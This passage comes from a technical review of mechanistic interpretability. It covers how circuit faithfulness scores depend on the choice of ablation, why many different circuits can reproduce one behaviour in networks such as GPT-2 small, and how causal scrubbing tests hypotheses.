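| Token positions | All, or specific ones | Specific |
| Direction | Ablate a clean run, or restore clean signals to a corrupted run | Ablate a clean run |
| Set | The circuit or the remainder | The remainder |

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The direction of replacement is similar to the choice between noising and denoising. The direction and the set of components replaced together determine whether a good result means the output changes or stays the same.

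Researchers measure faithfulness both by ablating the remainder and by restoring the circuit, but the two tests are not equivalent. Suppose head A belongs to the circuit, head B does not, and B passes A's signal to the output. Restoring A in a corrupted run also changes B, so the clean signal can reach the output through B. Ablating the remainder in a clean run blocks that route because B is ablated too.

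### Re-testing the indirect-object circuit

Miller and colleagues then repeated the IOI test with other choices. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. In such a test, a head that stays in the circuit sends its output to every later part of the network, including parts that the circuit does not connect it to. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the scores rose substantially. With the circuit's own token positions, the median was well over 100%, which means that the isolated circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network did. This result is awkward because that version of the test best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

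Replacing the remainder with values from individual ABC prompts gave lower scores than using means, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ignoring the circuit's token positions also lowered the scores, in some cases to below 0%, which means the circuit favours the wrong name. Scores rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the ratio. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then took the ratio, which here gives 2 / 2.5 = 80%. Taking the ratio for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The circuit therefore looks weaker than the network by the first method and stronger by the second, although it doesn't match the network on either prompt.

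Across real prompts, the middle half of the IOI scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers can arise when the network's logit difference is close to zero. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts.

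Later work has confirmed the 2024 finding that the score depends heavily on the replacement. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored several IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with three kinds of replacement. One of these, optimal ablation, uses learned constants.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 96% | 64% | 91% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 117% | 89% | 87% |
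| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 149% | 100% | 97% |

The Edge Pruning circuits are the furthest from 100% under mean ablation and the closest under resampling. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues used resampled scores to choose the sizes of the Edge Pruning and EAP-IG circuits, but that can't explain the 31-point drop for the circuit found by hand. Resampling doesn't always give the lower score. One ACDC circuit scored 73% under mean ablation and 92% under resampling on a task that involves completing Python documentation.

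A circuit can also score well on average but match the model poorly on a particular kind of prompt. Under mean ablation, the circuit found by hand agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but it reproduced only 15% of the model's mistakes. Under resampling, where its score is much lower, it reproduced 41% of them.

The choice of replacement matters most when a test replaces most of the network. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and identified the neurons and attention channels behind individual predictions. Replacing those parts changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. Keeping only those parts and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

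Oskin argues that zeros have an advantage in the second test for a reason unrelated to the circuit. Most of what the model writes at a position lowers the logit of the token it ends up predicting. Zeroing the remainder removes these contributions, so the predicted token's logit can even end up higher than in the intact model.

### When the replacement defines the task

These disagreements would matter less if one kind of ablation were correct. To check whether one is, Miller and colleagues studied models whose mechanism they already knew. They used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer without any training, so the program serves as an answer key.

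One compiled model, X-Proportion, computes the fraction of characters up to each position that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. The model has two layers with one attention head each, but it does not use the first head or the second MLP block. That leaves four nodes: the input, the first MLP block, the second head and the output.

The edge from the input straight to the second head is the interesting one. The program shows that the model uses only one piece of information from it, the position of each character. Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on how one ablates it:

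1. Under resample ablation, the edge carries its value from another input, such as z, w, w, y, x. The characters differ, but the third character is still in third place. The positions arrive unchanged, the output stays right, and the circuit doesn't need the edge.
2. Under zero ablation, the edge carries nothing. The head loses the positions, the output goes wrong, and the circuit needs the edge.

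Conmy and colleagues had used this model to test three search programs, including ACDC. Their reference circuit contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but the programs searched with resample ablation or approximations to it, and none fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues redefined the reference circuit as the edges needed under resample ablation, and changed the two programs that ablated nodes to ablate edges instead. All three programs then recovered the circuit perfectly. The earlier failures came from a mismatch between two definitions of the correct circuit, not from a weakness in the programs.

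So even complete knowledge of a network does not settle which edges are in the circuit for a set of prompts. The researcher also has to specify whether working out the positions is part of the task. The same choice arises in IOI, where Miller and colleagues recommend replacing the remainder with zeros if the researcher wants the circuit to include whatever determines that the next word should be a name. A mean over ABC prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Which prompts are averaged therefore matters as much as the decision to use a mean, since a mean over ordinary web text would preserve much less of that information.

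### Choosing the least harmful value

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) proposed a principled way to choose the replacement value. They point out that replacing a part's output can do two kinds of harm. Deletion removes information that later parts need, which is the harm researchers want to measure. Spoofing gives later parts misleading information. They may then process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

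One of Miller and colleagues' re-tests gives a clear example of spoofing. It used a circuit in the language model Pythia-2.8B that helps name which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When the researchers replaced all of the model's activations with their means, its accuracy was about 33%, the rate for random guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, accuracy was 0% for both the fully ablated model and the circuit, because the resampled activations supplied a wrong answer as well as removing the right one.

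Optimal ablation replaces a part's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a\* = arg minₐ E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))],

where X is a random prompt from the task, M(X) is the network's normal output, M_A(X, a) is its output when part A always sends the value a, and L measures the gap between the two. There is no direct formula for a\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

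Suppose a head sends 0 on half of the prompts and 10 on the other half. Always sending 0 causes no loss on half of the prompts and a loss of 2 on the others, for an average of 1. Always sending 10, or sending the value from a random prompt, also causes an average loss of 1. The mean, 5, causes a loss of 3 on every prompt, because the component that receives the signal has never received a value between 0 and 10. If gradient descent finds that −4 works as a neutral signal and causes a loss of only 0.8, then at least 2.2 of the mean's loss of 3 came from the choice of value and not from the missing information.

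Li and Janson proved that no method whose replacement value is independent of the current prompt can have a lower expected loss than a\*. Such a method draws its value from some distribution, so its expected loss is an average of the expected losses from constant values. That average cannot be lower than the expected loss from a\*, which is the lowest of any constant.

The choice of replacement made a large difference. For the median head or MLP block on IOI, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling from a random IOI prompt, and 11% as much as zero ablation. In circuits of 1,000 edges, optimal ablation gave a loss 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand also compared much better with other circuits under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower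 than theirs, while under the other methods, searches found smaller circuits with losses 84–85% lower.

Optimal ablation still leaves the researcher with choices. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value may convey something to later parts of the network. The best constants also depend on the circuit, so running ACDC with optimal ablation would require learning new ones for every edge tested. *MIB* used an approximation that needs less computation, with constants learned in advance. The resulting circuits scored about as well as those found with means, but worse than those found with corrupted prompts. Constants fitted to IOI prompts can also carry information those prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Because the constants are tuned to make the isolated circuit succeed, they could also put the network into a state it never enters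 in ordinary use.

### When the replacement leaks the answer

The proof covers only replacements that are independent of the prompt. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows how badly a test can go wrong without that condition. It examines flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system that researchers had trained to work out motion from video. The model's wiring is taken from maps of the real brain, and it has 604 classes of connection, each covering all the links from one type of cell to another.

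Dhawan looked for small sets of connections that reproduced the model's behaviour on eight clips of moving stripes. A set passed a clip if, with all other connections ablated, the decoded direction was within 45° of the full model's, the strength was between half and twice the full model's, and overall activity stayed within bounds. An earlier measure, which required only that the output be at least 80% of normal, had accepted sets of two to eight connections that passed at most two of the eight clips.

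One version of the test replaced the current in each ablated connection with that connection's average current over time in the full model's run on the same clip. In 16 of 20 searches, the program found a set that passed at least six clips, and the median number of connections needed was 4.5. Only three of these 16 sets contained a path from the light-sensitive cells to the part that reads out the motion. In the other 13, the retained connections could not carry information about the stripes from the input to the output. That information came from the averaged currents, which differ from clip to clip and so indicate which way the stripes are moving.

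With zeros in place of the averages, no search over up to 60 connections passed six clips in any of the ten models tested. Keeping the connections with the largest individual effects worked, but required a median of 320 of the 604. These figures don't give the circuit's true size either, since zeros also distort the result, but they show that the tiny circuits were an artefact.

To fix this, Dhawan computes the averages from other clips, whose stripes move in different directions from those in the clip under test. For single connections, the change made only a moderate difference, and about 16 of the 20 most important connections stayed the same. As in Oskin's tests, the replacement mattered much more when it supplied nearly all of the network's signals.

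Language-model researchers can take the same precaution. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) takes its averages from arithmetic problems that do not appear in the evaluation. Matched corrupted prompts are a harder case because they depend on the clean prompt by design, so information shared by the two prompts reaches the output without the circuit. This is acceptable if the researcher means to take the shared information for granted, but it is a leak if the claim about the circuit is meant to cover that information.

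### Different questions, or wrong answers?

One can accept these results without concluding that faithfulness scores are arbitrary. On this view, the scores differ because each kind of ablation addresses a different legitimate question. One kind tests which parts would produce the behaviour from nothing, while another tests which parts determine the choice between two names once the context calls for a name. A researcher who states the question and uses the matching ablation gets a meaningful answer.

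Dhawan's results partly support this view. EAP scores computed for zero ablation had an average correlation of only 0.13 with the effects of replacing connections with averages from other clips. When Dhawan adapted EAP to that replacement, the correlation rose to 0.87. Most of the disagreement came from using estimates for one intervention to predict the effects of another.

The argument also fully resolves the X-Proportion case, where both circuits are correct. It doesn't justify using a replacement that leaks the answer, because nobody wants to know which circuit works under that condition. It also rests on the assumption that a better circuit will get a better score once the question is fixed, which Geng and colleagues tested.

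Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the right kind of answer on new prompts with the remainder resampled. For most tasks, the right kind of answer was the one the intact network gives. They then checked whether the better circuit also got the better faithfulness score, based on KL divergence. For altered versions of the Greater-Than circuit, the worse circuit got the better score in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. A defender of the "different questions" view can discount the 53.4%, because Geng and colleagues had used resampling to decide which circuit was better.

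That defence does not apply to the circuits that EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-training method found in language models, because the score and the test both used resampling. The worse circuit still scored higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. Some of these cases may only reflect the difference between comparing whole probability distributions and comparing final answers. To see whether the replaced signals also contributed, Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. They kept the circuits unchanged and restored the intact network's signals on some of the excluded connections.

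In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one such restoration gave the better circuit the better score on both sets of prompts. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the excluded inputs of a single part, was enough. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, and the restored signals may contain information that the circuit would not compute itself, so the procedure is a diagnostic tool rather than a better score. It still shows that a small change in the surroundings can determine which circuit looks more faithful, even when the question stays the same.

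A circuit can also succeed under ablation in a way that the intact network never uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common interventions push activations outside their natural range. Its constructed examples include interventions that activate a hidden pathway and still produce the expected behaviour. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. Stating the question precisely does not solve this problem, because the test result would be the same whether or not the intervention succeeded for the right reason.

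Researchers have not settled on one replacement. Makou and colleagues resample edges. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean activations, because patching in early experiments made good scores easier to reach but produced unsatisfying circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses mean activations and, like *MIB*, measures each circuit against a fully ablated model, so the replacement affects both the circuit's output and the baseline. Suppose the network's logit difference is 3 and the circuit's is 2. The circuit's faithfulness is 2/3, or 67%, if the fully ablated model's logit difference is 0, but 3/4, or 75%, if it is −1.

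Some measurements depend much less on the replacement than others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well a ranking of GPT-2 small's heads picks out the IOI backup heads, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75 across four kinds of replacement, while a ranking that accounts for what else has been ablated stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports the dependence directly by measuring the effect of the same sets of heads under removal and under patching in both directions.

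## Can very different cuts of one network be equally faithful?

Several circuits can reach the same faithfulness score while sharing few connections, even when the network, the prompts and the method of ablating the rest of the network stay the same. Researchers disagree about whether the network has several mechanisms for the task or each circuit loosely describes a single mechanism.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

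In a small enough network, one can check every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this for networks that compute simple logical functions in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They borrow a term from statistics and call an explanation identifiable if only one candidate meets the criteria for a good explanation.

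Méloux and colleagues tried two ways of building an explanation. The circuit-first approach is to find a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its neurons do. They deleted everything outside each candidate circuit and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the recorded activations. The circuits had an average of 536 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

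The algorithm-first approach starts with a logical formula and looks for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. A set of neurons counts as a match only if, when their activations from a run on one input are copied into a run on another, the output changes exactly as it does when the same swap is made in the formula. Both formulas tried on this network passed this test, and together they matched the network in 159 different ways.

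These totals include many near-duplicates. A circuit only had to be accurate, so a perfect circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection count as two. Many interpretations also differ only in how a neuron would respond to combinations of signals that never occur. In one circuit from a second XOR network, one hidden neuron is on when the two inputs agree, and another is on when they differ. The output neuron receives both signals, and it can be interpreted as reversing the first or copying the second. Both interpretations give the same output for every input, because exactly one of the two hidden neurons is always on. Only forcing both neurons into the same state could distinguish the interpretations, and the circuit-first criterion doesn't include such a test.

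The algorithm-first criterion includes interventions and excludes much more. In the second network, 4 of 56 possible XOR formulas passed. Two of these, "at least one input, and not both" and "neither both nor none", are effectively the same because they use the same neurons with on and off swapped. The step "at least one input" could still be in either of two neurons.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. Preferring the smallest circuit would leave fewer explanations, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

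### Two circuits with 4% of their edges in common

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead searched GPT-2 small for circuits that differ as much as possible. Like Edge Pruning, their method trains a mask over the edges, but deleted edges carry zeros instead of values from a corrupted prompt. (They call a circuit that works under this condition a "sheaf".) Having found one circuit R, they train a new mask to minimise

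L = L_fidelity + λₛ L_sparsity + λ꜀ L_complete + λₒ · (1/|E|) Σ σ(ℓₑ), summed over the edges e in R.

The first three terms reward right answers, few edges, and a remainder that cannot do the task. In the last term, |E| is the number of edges in the network, and σ(ℓₑ) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the new mask favours edge e. This term therefore penalises each edge that the search reuses from the old circuit. The λs set the weight of each term.

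On IOI, this produced two circuits that look equally good:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the remainder | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The penalty exaggerates the difference, but two circuits that Chen and colleagues found without it, from different random starts, still overlapped by only 18.5%. On eight other tasks, most of them grammatical, pairs of circuits found with the penalty overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was more than 91% accurate.

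Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20. That is a demanding standard, since an edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each run would have only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. Many more edges could therefore appear in most of the runs.

Other search methods are also unstable, to different degrees. ACDC tests the heads within a layer in numerical order, although the numbers are arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order and kept the threshold, the circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. With Edge Pruning, the objective mattered a great deal:

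| Edge Pruning's objective on IOI | Average edges | Edges in every run | Lowest overlap between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the network's whole output distribution (KL divergence) | 499 | 226 | 34% |
| Get the task's answer right (cross-entropy) | 320 | 35 | 6.4% |

Different runs can thus produce different circuits partly because each circuit has to reproduce only a little of the network's behaviour. When the circuits have to reproduce more of it, they are more alike.

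### Why sums allow many circuits

The residual stream is a sum, and many different sets of numbers have similar sums. Suppose that six heads each add 1 to the logit difference in favour of the right name, while the input contributes −2.5. The whole network then has a logit difference of 3.5, and any three heads give 0.5, which is still positive and so gives the right answer. There are 20 ways to choose three heads from six, so a researcher who scores circuits by accuracy could publish any of 20 circuits. Heads 1 to 3 and heads 4 to 6 would both score 100%, with no heads in common.

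But these circuits fail the completeness test. Ablating heads 1 to 3 leaves heads 4 to 6, which still produce the right answer, so the remainder's accuracy is 100%. In GPT-2 small, the remainders of A and B scored about 46%. The example shows how two circuits can be equally accurate, but the IOI result must have another explanation.

Chen and colleagues turn the idea into a general argument. They assume that the effects of edges on the output add up, at least approximately. Let sₑ list the effects of edge e on every output in the test, so that a circuit C contributes S(C) = Σ sₑ, summed over its edges. If no single effect is larger than B, every entry of S(C) for a circuit of s edges lies between −sB and sB. Dividing that range into steps of size δ sorts the circuits into at most

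K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

boxes, where D is the number of outputs in the test (prompts times logits). If the network has E edges, the number of circuits of size s is the binomial coefficient "E choose s". When this exceeds K, at least two circuits must share a box, so their contributions differ by at most δ on every output. If a box is crowded enough, it must also contain two circuits with little overlap.

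The counting shows only that the two circuits' outputs are close to each other. Both could still be far from the full network's, and the proof needs a further assumption to rule this out. The counting also cannot guarantee that any two circuits match on an ordinary test set of several hundred prompts. With one edge per head or MLP block, as in the proof, GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and therefore 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. Even the coarsest grid has two steps per output, so a test with 156 outputs has 2¹⁵⁶ boxes, as many as there are circuits. Matches may still be common, because prompts from the same template tend to affect a given edge in similar ways, but only experiments can show this.

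Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asks only for the first step. This usually made the intermediate answer ("France") more likely than the final one ("Paris"), while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

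Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. A scaled sum of the neurons' separate effects accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, depending on the model, so the effects were roughly additive. Among the questions where all twelve neurons together changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. This was more common when the model was unsure, happening in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits and in 4 of 13 where it led by more, although Yavuz chose that cutoff after seeing some of the results.

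Addition would produce the same pattern. In the six-head network, the answer changes only when the network loses four heads, so no two separate groups can each change it. If the input contributed −4.5 instead of −2.5, the lead would be only 1.5 and losing any two heads would change the answer, so the six heads could form three separate groups that each change it. However, Yavuz's subsets are each enough to change an answer, while a faithful circuit has to be enough to produce one. Two groups that can each change an answer may both be parts of a single mechanism that requires them.

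### Does the second circuit work inside the network?

Ablating circuit A directly tests whether B is a second mechanism, because it leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, all but the 96 that B shares with A. If B could do the task in the running network, ablating A should do little harm. Instead, accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though B succeeds when everything else is set to zero.

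One explanation is that the rest of the network pushes towards the wrong name. Suppose A and B have no edges in common and each adds 3 to the logit difference, while a third group of edges, N, contributes −4:

| What is running | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and N | 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 | Right |
| A alone | 3 | Right |
| B alone | 3 | Right |
| Everything except A | 3 − 4 = −1 | Wrong |
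| Everything except B | 3 − 4 = −1 | Wrong |

This invented network reproduces the pattern in the IOI results. Both circuits are perfectly accurate, the network fails when either is removed, and the two do not overlap. The intact network gets the answer right only because A and B together outweigh N, so either circuit alone describes only half of the mechanism. GPT-2 small also contains parts that act like N, including the negative name mover heads.

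Alternatively, A and B may share the few edges that matter most, since the overlap figure counts every edge equally. Chen and colleagues searched the 11 edges common to their 20 circuits for the smallest subset that still worked. They found a chain of three edges that runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output. With every other edge set to zero, the network chose the right name on 86.7% of prompts. Deleting the three edges from the larger circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that excluded these edges found no circuit above 80%. So A and B very probably both depend on edges from this chain.

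The same edges matter in the full network, as Chen and colleagues found by deleting them and leaving everything else intact:

| Core edges deleted from the full network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that no single edge in the chain is indispensable. But when any two are removed, the network ranks the wrong name above the right one on more than two-thirds of prompts, so these edges are hardly interchangeable with the thousands of others. The result is also strange, because cutting one edge already breaks the chain, and it remains unexplained why a second cut does so much more damage.

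When Chen and colleagues split the prompts by the order of the names and searched for a separate circuit in each half, they did find circuits without the three edges. But the right answer is always the first name in the sentence in one half and the second in the other, so a circuit for either half can succeed by position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice. These circuits may avoid the three edges because they solve an easier task.

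The three-edge circuit's accuracy score is also a weak test, because it counts an answer as right if "Mary" gets a higher probability than "John", even if the circuit would rank a hundred other words above both. Head 10.7 is one of the two negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which lower the probability of the names they attend to. The three-edge circuit has no connection to the head's queries or keys, so the head can't attend selectively and presumably averages over the whole sentence. "John" appears twice in that sentence and "Mary" once, so the head would lower "John" more and favour the right name, whose probability it usually lowers. If this explanation is correct, the circuit is a side effect of setting everything else to zero and is little evidence of how GPT-2 small does the task.

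### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues also found many circuits for one task, but they interpret them as versions of a single mechanism. One researcher, Jingcheng Niu, worked on both papers. Makou and colleagues' method did not encourage the circuits to differ, and they scored answers more strictly, counting one as right only if it was the model's top choice among all tokens. The task was to copy from a list. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target.

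They drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts in each of five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits. Removing a circuit's edges from the network reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero in every case.

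Circuits from different bands overlapped by an average of 76% in the smallest model and 36.6% in the largest. Circuits for rare words were also consistently bigger in the four larger models. But in the largest model, even circuits from the same band overlapped by only 38.5%, so different edges alone may not mean that the models copy rare and common words in different ways.

To test for specialisation, Makou and colleagues took the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy. Edges that specialise in rare words should help mainly with rare words. They compared the gains with a ratio:

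transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition.

In the 410-million-parameter model, the extra edges raised accuracy by 45.0 points on their own condition and 43.4 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 96%. Across the five models, transfer efficiency ranged from 81% to 97%. The same number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points. Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization", in which the circuits look specialised but the edges that distinguish them help with every kind of word.

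The size of the common core depends on how strictly one defines it. Edges that appeared in all five conditions preserved 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The larger models have a shared core, but counting only the edges found in every condition misses most of it. The 11 edges common to Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits may also leave out most of a shared core.

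Makou and colleagues also tested the models without using circuits. They copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt with words from one band into a prompt with words from another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output changed to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band succeeded at almost the same rate. Later layers can therefore use the copied information whichever band it comes from, which is hard to reconcile with separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

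A failure to find two mechanisms is informative only if the tests could have found them. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule is to copy a token from the prompt, and the other is to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of the ten models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table relied on MLP blocks. The same tests then gave very different results from those for the word bands:

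| | Two rules (small transformers) | Word bands (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 79% | 39–79% |
| Overlap between conditions | 21% | 37–76% |
| Transfer efficiency | −6% | 81–97% |

The control shows that the method can detect two mechanisms when they use different parts of a network, but not that it would detect a subtler mixture in a pretrained model.

In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, the edges specific to one band again helped the others, with transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99% on the bands with matched word lengths. However, individual circuits were not always interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for the rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the more common words, but circuits for the common bands reached only 72% on the rarer words, which Makou and colleagues attribute to the common-word circuits being smaller. Another limit is that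 the main results use resampled values. With zeros, which Chen and colleagues used, the copying circuits in models with at least 410 million parameters fell to near chance, so that test could not show whether they were equivalent.

### Scoring edges or whole components

Whether two circuits appear equivalent also depends on which edges the evaluation keeps. Makou and colleagues distinguish edge-level scoring, which keeps only the edges in the circuit, from source-level scoring, which keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. Wang and colleagues used source-level scoring to test the IOI circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components and the circuit includes one of those connections. Edge-level scoring ablates the other 49, while source-level scoring keeps them.

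A circuit's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether edges or sources are scored. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions gave an accuracy of about 12% with edge-level scoring and 97% with source-level scoring. The difference was 85 points in that model and 22 points in the smallest. Source-level scoring is the looser test, and it would make an incomplete core look like nearly the whole mechanism.

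Source-level scoring also hides differences between circuits that use the same components with different wiring. Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B share only 4.1% of their edges but 64% of their nodes. Each circuit uses about 70% of the network's nodes, so random sets of the same sizes would overlap by about 54%. Because a source-level test would leave most of the network running for both circuits, it could hardly distinguish them.

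Edge-level scoring is the right test for a circuit published as a list of edges. For a circuit published as a list of heads, source-level scoring may match the claim better, but a high score supports only the choice of heads, not any particular set of connections between them.

### Many mechanisms, or many descriptions of one?

Chen and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small contains several mechanisms for IOI and that all of them, unlike the backup heads, are active in ordinary use. Makou and colleagues are more cautious and distinguish three possible sources of variation: the search may be unstable, several small subgraphs may each be enough to reproduce the behaviour, or the network may have independent pathways. Their results support the first two. They consider the third possible but unproven, because showing it would require ablating several circuits in a targeted way.

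For IOI, the evidence favours the view that the different circuits are descriptions of one mechanism. The failure of A's remainder is much easier to explain if both circuits are fragments of a larger mechanism or share a bottleneck than if B is an independent pathway. A single mechanism need not be small. In the invented network with A, B and N, the mechanism includes all three groups, and no sparse circuit describes it correctly.

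The case for several mechanisms is stronger when the prompts vary. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits that EAP-IG found on different variants of the same task. Both circuits remained faithful on each other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Some circuits may have failed only because they left out edges that matter little for their own variant but a lot for the other. But different mechanisms are a reasonable explanation where neither circuit works on the other variant. This supports the claim that a network can handle different prompts in different ways. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that a network has several complete mechanisms for the same prompts.

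Testing the stronger claim, that the circuits are independent mechanisms, requires ablating them separately and together in the otherwise intact network. The behaviour should persist when either circuit is ablated and disappear when both are. Heads 1 to 3 and heads 4 to 6 of the six-head network pass this test, but circuits A and B fail because ablating either one reduces GPT-2 small to guessing.

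## How can one test whether the excluded components matter?

A researcher who publishes a single circuit claims that one can explain the behaviour without the rest of the network. That claim can mean more than one thing, and the right test depends on which one the researcher means.

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two meanings of the claim that a component doesn't matter. The more sensible one is that the component's output carries no information relevant to the task. The network may still depend on the output's usual range of values, as long as it doesn't matter which value goes with which prompt. The literal meaning is that the network doesn't use the output at all, so replacing it with an enormous number, or with the error value NaN ("not a number"), should change nothing. Researchers can't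 mean this, because in practice such a replacement would destroy the behaviour.

### Holding the remainder still

The simplest test fixes every excluded component's output at a constant, such as zero or its mean. If the circuit still works, it doesn't depend on how those outputs vary with the prompt, though it may still depend on the constants.

Niels and Iván, two researchers in the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, built a small example in which node A does the whole task. Two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the output node adds all three signals, so the constants cancel. Freezing either constant node at its mean has no effect, because it already outputs that value on every prompt. Freezing only one at zero makes the answer completely wrong.

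Wang and colleagues' three criteria can't determine the boundary of this circuit. The circuit of all three nodes is faithful, complete and minimal under zero ablation, and so is A alone. A circuit of A and the +1 node fails the completeness test, but removing the +1 node makes it complete, although one would expect an incomplete circuit to need more nodes. The result also depends on how the nodes are defined. If a researcher treats the two constants as a single node, removing it does no harm, so the larger circuit is no longer minimal.

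Freezing an excluded component can also make a circuit look better than the network. Suppose a circuit always adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the right name, while an excluded head adds 2 in favour of whichever name comes first. If the right name comes first on half of the prompts, the network's logit difference is 3 on those and −1 on the others. The head's mean contribution is zero, so the circuit is right every time under mean ablation, although the network is wrong half of the time. If the head's output were resampled from other prompts instead, the circuit would also be wrong half of the time.

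### Resampling by the rules of the hypothesis

Causal scrubbing resamples the components outside the circuit and also tests the researcher's claims about the components inside it. The researcher must state a hypothesis as a graph of the network, a simpler graph of the steps it supposedly performs, and a mapping from each step to a part of the network. The program then swaps inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that they are interchangeable.

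In one of Redwood Research's examples, a network receives three numbers and should answer "yes" if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines their results, while component C and the third number don't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), a round of scrubbing could go as follows:

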